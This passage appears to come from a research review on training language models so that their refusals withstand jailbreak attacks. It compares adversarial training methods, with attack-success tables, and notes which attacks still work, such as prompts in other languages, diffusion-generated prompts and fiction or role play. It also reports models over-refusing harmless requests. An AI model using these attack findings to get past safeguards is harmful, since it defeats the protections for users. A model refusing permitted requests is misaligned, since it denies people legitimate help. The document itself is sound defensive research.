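The loss is lowest when σ(z) = w. At w = 0.5, the best z is zero, so the model learns no preference between the two answers. At w = 0.8, the best z is 1.39, and a larger z raises the loss. When both labels favour A, the loss keeps falling as z grows.

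To measure the effect of conflict, the researchers made training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They tested two DPO-based methods on Alpaca-7B and repeated one BeaverTails experiment on Llama 2 7B. The Pareto fronts got steadily worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. One of the methods, DPO soups, trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. At 90% conflict, it left Alpaca-7B barely better than before preference training.

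Removing the conflicting pairs would discard more than half of BeaverTails, so it isn't a simple solution. Lower conflict also narrowed the range of balances a developer could get by changing the weights. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of conflict from that of content, because the conflicting pairs may concern different requests from the other pairs.

The researchers instead had the model write and revise new answers, then kept the ones it scored above both original answers on every objective. Training on these answers raised the BeaverTails rewards by an average of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. When one answer is both safer and more helpful than the others, it is the better choice at any safety weight.

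### Can a tuned weighted sum do as well?

Two studies from 2022 suggest that much of the apparent advantage of Pareto methods comes from badly tuned baselines. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every loss the same weight and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping. No specialized optimizer they tested, including MGDA and PCGrad, consistently did better across image and reinforcement learning benchmarks. They suggest that these optimizers work partly by reducing overfitting, which developers can do with less computation.

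In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights instead. They trained models to translate English into French and a second language, and traced a Pareto front by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. When the second language was Chinese or German, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods only reached points on this front. In most runs, the weights these methods chose barely changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

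When the second language was Romanian, which had far less data, a weighted sum did better than the specialized methods on both languages. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the extra compute for a deeper model instead improved translation for both languages.

Xin and colleagues also found that testing only a few learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Repeating runs with new seeds therefore isn't enough to show that one method beats another. This problem could also affect the comparisons of RACO, GAPO and PAMA with their baselines.

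A weighted sum can reach every point on the front if all the losses are convex, but neural network losses generally aren't. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that weighted sums generally miss part of the front in certain linear networks that are too small to do every task well. In the paper's experiment on predicting forces in a robot arm, most of the models trained with 100,000 random weightings of three tasks favoured one or two tasks, while MGDA found a balanced model that none of the weightings reached.

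This proves that tuning the weights can't always replace a Pareto method, but the result may not apply to large language models. Hu and colleagues point out that a large enough network can do every task as well as possible at once, so the Pareto front is a single point that any weighting reaches. Safety and helpfulness can still conflict in a large model if the same answers are labeled good for one and bad for the other.

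They also suggest choosing at random between two models for each input. In the three-model example, an equal chance of using (0, 1) or (1, 0) gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced model. But this would be a poor defence because an attacker could keep trying until the less safe model answered.

More recent results are mixed. *AutoScale* (2025) describes weighted sums as competitive in practice and treats finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) found large gains in some tasks. For example, multi-objective reinforcement learning raised the share of generated molecules that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. But one optimizer improved an image model with five objectives and worsened a related model with three.

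The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), which used nine methods to train models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine, including MGDA, made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum had this problem, while seven of the others improved all three objectives. PAMA failed to learn on either model, possibly because it ignores answers that fall short on any one objective.

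So a Pareto method can beat a particular fixed weight on one model and fail on another. Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a simple rule. For a small training step of size η,

change in an objective ≈ η · covariance of its reward with the combined score

The covariance is taken over the model's own answers. If answers with a high combined score tend to be less accurate, training lowers accuracy even as the combined score rises. The paper's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with a fixed weighted sum, though accuracy still declined from its peak with COVER.

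### Robustness was not one of the objectives

None of these language-model methods used the adaptive attack success rate (ASR) as an objective. RACO optimized preference losses, GAPO and the method in *Beyond Compromise* optimized scores from reward models, and PAMA optimized a harmlessness reward alongside length. Their safety tests also used judge models and fixed prompts. Harmlessness scores could therefore improve entirely because of better answers to ordinary requests. Similarly, in the one-number example, the safety loss kept falling while robustness got worse.

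The rule from Lu and Jiang predicts how rewards change on the training prompts, but an optimized attack searches for prompts outside that set, so the rule doesn't fill this gap.

The closest example comes from image classifiers. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue and colleagues treated the losses on ordinary images and freshly attacked images as two objectives. When the two gradients agreed closely enough, they used only the ordinary one. Otherwise, they added the adversarial gradient with a weight that depended on how much the two conflicted. For a language model, the loss on R2D2's continually updated attack prompts could similarly serve as a third objective.

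A cheaper option is to train models at several safety weights with any of these methods, then discard any model that another clearly dominates on adaptive ASR, over-refusal and usefulness.

The developer would also have to decide which attack success rate to use. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the average over all attempts and the share of harmful requests that at least one attempt breaks. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 10% of all attempts succeed. If one attempt succeeds on every request, the attacker breaks all 100. If all the successes fall on ten requests, the attacker breaks only those ten. In that study, training made many requests resistant to every human-written jailbreak template tested, while the average for those templates barely changed. If attackers can keep trying, the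 share of requests that at least one attempt breaks is the more useful objective.

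## Which changes to training make refusals hold under attack?

Refusals hold up best when developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. In the cleanest comparison, ordinary refusal training barely changed the attack success rate (ASR) under Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on one model, while training on the same data with an attack built in cut it by about half. Early stopping, CHES filtering, the DOOR loss and recovery examples each correct a particular fault in training, but none generates new attacks as the model changes. Methods that generate new attacks still fail against some attacks, mostly kinds that weren't part of the training, and several make models refuse many more harmless requests.

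### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training of a language model has the same objective as for an image classifier, with harmful requests in place of images:

minimize over θ: mean over harmful requests x of the largest ℓ(x + δ; θ) for δ in Δ(x)

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and Δ(x) for the allowed changes, but δ now changes a prompt or the model's representation of it. The attack step looks for a δ that makes a particular harmful answer h as likely as possible. The training step keeps that δ and updates the model to lower

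−log π(r | x + δ) + log π(h | x + δ) + λ · L_keep

As in R2D2, the first term makes the refusal r more likely, the second makes h less likely, and L_keep is a loss on ordinary conversations. The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* therefore adds cutoffs to keep training from pushing either of the first two terms too far.

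The compute needed for adversarial training depends mainly on what the attack step changes. R2D2 changes tokens, so it has to test hundreds of possible replacements at each step of its search. Two methods from 2024 change continuous numbers instead, so they can use the gradient directly to make adjustments. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from *Efficient Adversarial Training*, changes the embeddings of the input tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Sheshadri and colleagues used, changes the activations inside the network. A later method, ReFAT, skips the search and removes the refusal direction.

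| Method | What it changes | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | Tokens | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Internal activations | 11 | 11 |
| ReFAT | The refusal direction | 1.5 | 1 |

On the same type of GPU, R2D2 took about 6 seconds per training example and CAT about 0.05.

Methods that need less compute than R2D2 cover a different set of attacks. R2D2 trains on text that an attacker could type, but only on the kind of suffix that GCG finds. In the CAT experiments, each embedding could move by only 5–10% of the average embedding's length, which is probably too little to turn one word into another. CAT therefore thoroughly covers the area close to each training prompt, including many points that no text can reach, but it adds no new wordings. A change to the activations can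 represent many prompts with the same internal effect, though developers can't easily tell whether any real prompt has that effect. Developers still have to test whether changing embeddings or activations during training protects against real prompts.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that successful attacks on three chat models tended to push the activations away from the refusal direction. This held for prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its normal level, most of the attacks stopped working. This doesn't show that weakening the signal is the only way to break a model, because they studied only successful attacks, and restoring the signal might cause a refusal whatever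 the attack had done.

Their method, ReFAT, imitates this effect during training. When the model reads a harmful request, ReFAT removes the refusal direction at every layer with some probability, and trains the model to refuse either way. The model then has to rely on other evidence that the request is harmful. Because the refusal direction shifts during training, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

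Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 XSTest examples. For comparison, they ran ordinary refusal training on the same data without removing the refusal direction. They tested the models on 400 requests and averaged the grades of three automatic judges. The last column gives ASR when the attacker ablates the refusal direction.

| Model | Training | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | Direction ablated |
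|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| | CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| | ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| | CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| | ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
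| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| | CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% |
| | ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training cut ASR on plain requests by more than half in every model but changed it by at most 7 points under GCG. The 1.2-point rise on Llama under GCG could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that the training did harm. Training on the same data with the refusal direction removed (ReFAT) lowered ASR under GCG to 12–17%. CAT did about as well as ReFAT under GCG, but ReFAT was clearly better under PAIR, particularly on Mistral.

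These gains held under the standard attacks at their default settings. Apart from ablation, which ReFAT trains against, Yu and colleagues did not design an attack around the defence. The attacks that still succeeded suggest where such an attack might work. Many of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama led it to answer in another language or in very informal English. The harmless requests that Yu and colleagues used to compute the refusal direction were in standard English, so the direction may not represent refusal well in other settings.

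The training lowered MT-Bench scores by only 0.07 to 0.26 points out of 10, less than ordinary refusal training did. The Llama model complied with 97.6% of held-out XSTest prompts, up from 97.2% before training. The XSTest result is limited evidence about over-refusal, because the training data included other XSTest prompts and the judges were classifiers made to assess safety, not over-refusal.

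### Covering more kinds of prompt

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) begin with failures like these in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They point out that a model can resist an elaborate suffix and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. In their view, researchers have concentrated on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected how few prompts they start from. As a result, the loss can be low on those prompts but high across all the prompts people might write.

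Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, one token at a time. A diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also work backwards from an answer to prompts that might have produced it. DAT works in four steps:

1. Take the opening of a harmful answer from HarmBench's training set.
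2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could lead to it.
3. Test them on the model being trained and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers.
4. Run CAT on the prompts that remain, about 1,600 in total.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They also retested several earlier defences, including MixAT, which trains on both GCG suffixes and changes to embeddings. The "inpainting" attack in the table uses a diffusion model to generate prompts, and "any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. All figures are for Llama-3-8B.

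| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
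| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

In the retest, GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N each succeeded on at most 15% of requests against the earlier defences (CAT, LAT and MixAT), but inpainting succeeded on at least 77% against each defence. A developer who had tested with only the first three attacks would have thought these models were fairly robust.

DAT's own advantage is harder to judge, because it appears almost entirely under inpainting, which uses the same diffusion method that produced DAT's training prompts. That test therefore used new requests with a familiar type of attack. Under the other attacks, MixAT did about as well as DAT on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. With inpainting included, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests against the DAT-trained Qwen model, compared with 75% for MixAT. On the same model, PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests against DAT and 14% against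 CAT, which is stronger evidence that DAT helps against a type of attack it wasn't trained on. The main comparison doesn't include translated or past-tense requests, although these motivated the method.

Still, both parts of DAT mattered in the experiments. Training on the diffusion prompts without CAT left the model at 88% under Best-of-N, and CAT alone left it at 88% under inpainting. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal rates of compliance with harmless prompts, the model resisted 78% of inpainting attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each request, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

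Adding varied prompts kept making refusals more robust without making the model more cautious. As the number of prompts per request rose from 1 to 16, the attack success rate under inpainting fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered stayed around 40%. Hu and colleagues matched the number of updates across their models, so variety probably explains the improvement better than longer training does.

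They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the worst-case loss on any prompt is at most M in size, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε. (The measure of difference, total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.) The average worst-case loss on the diffusion model's prompts then differs from the average on real prompts by at most

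2 · M · ε

With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, for example, the difference is at most 1. So a better diffusion model gives a better guarantee, but the theorem doesn't give the size of ε in practice. It also doesn't strictly apply to the prompts that DAT trains on, because keeping 16 of every 1,000 changes their distribution.

DAT reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as CAT. Qwen's share fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with CAT. DAT also lowered Qwen's accuracy on an easy science test from 86.2% to 81.6%. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the lost compliance by changing the weight on L_keep and the number of attack steps. But when compliance was close to its original rate, DAT was only about as robust to inpainting attacks as the earlier methods, which stopped fewer than a quarter of them.

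ReFAT may also refuse more harmless prompts than its own evaluation suggests. Yu and colleagues report that a LAT version of Llama-3-8B complied with 98.0% of XSTest prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues report 44.4% for what appears to be the same model. The two studies must be measuring compliance differently, because even the original Llama scored 97.2% in one and 66.0% in the other.

### Training against an attacker that learns

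*CHASE* gets its variety from a second language model that learns by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests as attacks, without having seen any jailbreak templates. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting past the model's refusals and one for getting an answer that fulfils the original request. Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker gains nothing from a rewrite that gets an answer by making the request harmless.

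The researchers first use reinforcement learning to train the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse about 800 successful rewrites and 800 of the original requests. After this stage it refuses only 48% of the rewrites, so they sample many answers to each rewrite, select the best refusals, and fine-tune the model on these and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

A second defender was trained in the same way on prompts from PAIR to see whether the source of the attacks mattered. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, where 0 means a refusal and 1 means a convincing and specific harmful answer. Each score is an average over two sets of 100 requests. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and the translation attack translates them into languages with little training data.

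| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained with CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on PAIR prompts gave strong protection against PAIR but little against other attacks. CHASE's defender improved against four of the five attacks, none of which it had trained on, which supports the view that training on varied attacks leads to broader robustness. But CHASE's defender may resist more kinds of attack partly because it refuses more requests in general. The researchers don't report over-refusal for the defender trained on PAIR prompts, so the two can't be compared on this.

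The gain was smallest against PAIR, which keeps adjusting its prompts in response to the defender's replies. On the JailbreakBench requests, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training. The score fell only because its answers to the rest became less convincing and specific. Prompts that GCG had made for other models never worked on the defender, but the researchers didn't run a new GCG search against it, so its robustness to a direct GCG attack is unknown.

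CHASE also made the defender less useful. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. It answered all 100 ordinary requests but only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and only 8% of those about harmless contexts such as games and stories. The attacker had relied heavily on fiction and role play, so the defender seems to have learned to treat fiction itself as a sign of harm. Ordinary refusal training causes the same problem when models learn to refuse based on surface cues. The harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, and adding harmless fiction might have helped, as adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones did in other studies.

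Repeating the whole cycle further improved robustness to these attacks, lowering the average StrongREJECT score from 0.27 after one round to 0.16 after two and 0.12 after three. The paper gives no over-refusal figures for the later rounds, though, so the extra robustness may have come with even more refusals of harmless fiction.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that a disguised harmful request can be hard to recognize, but that the harm is usually clear in the answer. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, avoids the need to recognize every disguise. The model writes a short summary of the answer it would give, compares the summary with a safety policy, and then either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final reply.

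The training set has about 80,000 examples. More than half are harmless, including 29,000 prompts written like jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. They compared these with a model fine-tuned on WildJailbreak, which has ordinary answers and refusals. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, as graded by HarmBench's classifier. "Reasoning" is the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

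| Training | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 67.1% | 73.5% | 5.6% | 78.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 16% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 5.2% | 72.1% |
| Answer-Then-Check, supervised | 2% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 75.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | – | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |

These attacks were adaptive, and the GCG search targeted the way this model begins its output. The GCG test used only 50 requests, but the difference between 2% and 42% is too large to be due to chance. The training set contained PAIR prompts made for another model, so TAP is the better test of a new type of attack.

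The drop in over-refusal is unusual for a method that makes a model this much more robust. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before this training and 97.2% after the supervised version. CHASE, which started from the same model, answered only 44.4%. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Cao and colleagues also trained a version on 63,000 examples built only from WildJailbreak prompts, which helps separate the effect of the answer format from that of the extra attack prompts. Its ASR under TAP was 21.1%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training on WildJailbreak, so the format appears to help. But under GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates, the new format raised ASR from 0.6% to 24.9%. Adding prompts from other attacks to the training set lowered it to 4.2%.

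Cao and colleagues used the least training data. With just 500 examples, Qwen2.5-7B became about as safe as with the full set. They trained on this subset for 15 passes instead of 2, but the model still saw about 21 times fewer examples in total, counting repeats. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker because they tested the model only on plain requests and on attack prompts that didn't adapt to it. We don't know whether 500 examples would be enough under PAIR, TAP or GCG.

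In the supervised version of the method, the hidden summary often contains harmful material, even when the final reply is a refusal. A company can hide the summary from its users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. Reinforcement learning largely solved this problem by rewarding safe summaries as well as safe replies. Attacks can also target the check itself, and one of these raised ASR on a set of PAIR prompts from 10.2% to 21.7% for the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues didn't report this test for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

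Writing and checking a summary increased Qwen's time on a set of mathematics problems from 58 to 77 seconds. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without the check trained Qwen to skip it on ordinary questions, which cut the time to 62 seconds with little change in safety. The models responded to harmful requests faster than before because a refusal is shorter than a full answer.

Answer-Then-Check can also teach a model to give a safe answer instead of a flat refusal. The training set includes 524 examples of supportive replies to requests about self-harm. Two judge models compared the supervised versions' replies with flat refusals on 153 test prompts, many of them disguised, and preferred the supportive replies 88–95% of the time. This shows that the replies were better for the user, but not that they made the model harder to attack. The experiment covers only self-harm, where a supportive reply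 is clearly useful. A safe alternative may be harder to find when someone asks for help with a crime.

### Does more adversarial training keep helping?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied what happens as attackers and defenders use more computing power. They turned language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples.

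More rounds consistently improved robustness. On several tasks, ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds took it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Robustness didn't decline late in training as it had in the image classifiers, possibly because each round brought newly attacked examples, whereas the classifiers had gone through the same images many times.

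But the attacker gained more from extra computing power than the defender did. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means that

attack compute ≈ k · (defence compute)^s

where k and s are constants for a given model. In every case s was less than 1, so an attacker could cancel out a doubling of the defender's effort by less than doubling their own. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more. In practice the comparison may be kinder to the defender than this suggests, since a developer pays for training once and an attacker may have to pay for each new prompt. This advantage shrinks if a single suffix works on many requests.

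Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more compute. They were also harder to attack when given the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack, but none of the models they tested had reached that point.

Training against GCG suffixes also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. When the attacker put the string shortly before the end of the prompt, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the start of the prompt, the protection didn't reliably carry over at any model size.

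These experiments show that repeated adversarial training can keep improving robustness, but extending this finding to refusals is an inference. A spam filter chooses between two labels, while a chat model can comply with a harmful request in many ways and can become less useful by refusing too much. Howe and colleagues attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG and found that the larger ones were harder to break. But they didn't adversarially train those models, so the results don't show how the benefits of adversarial training would grow in a model that has to refuse.
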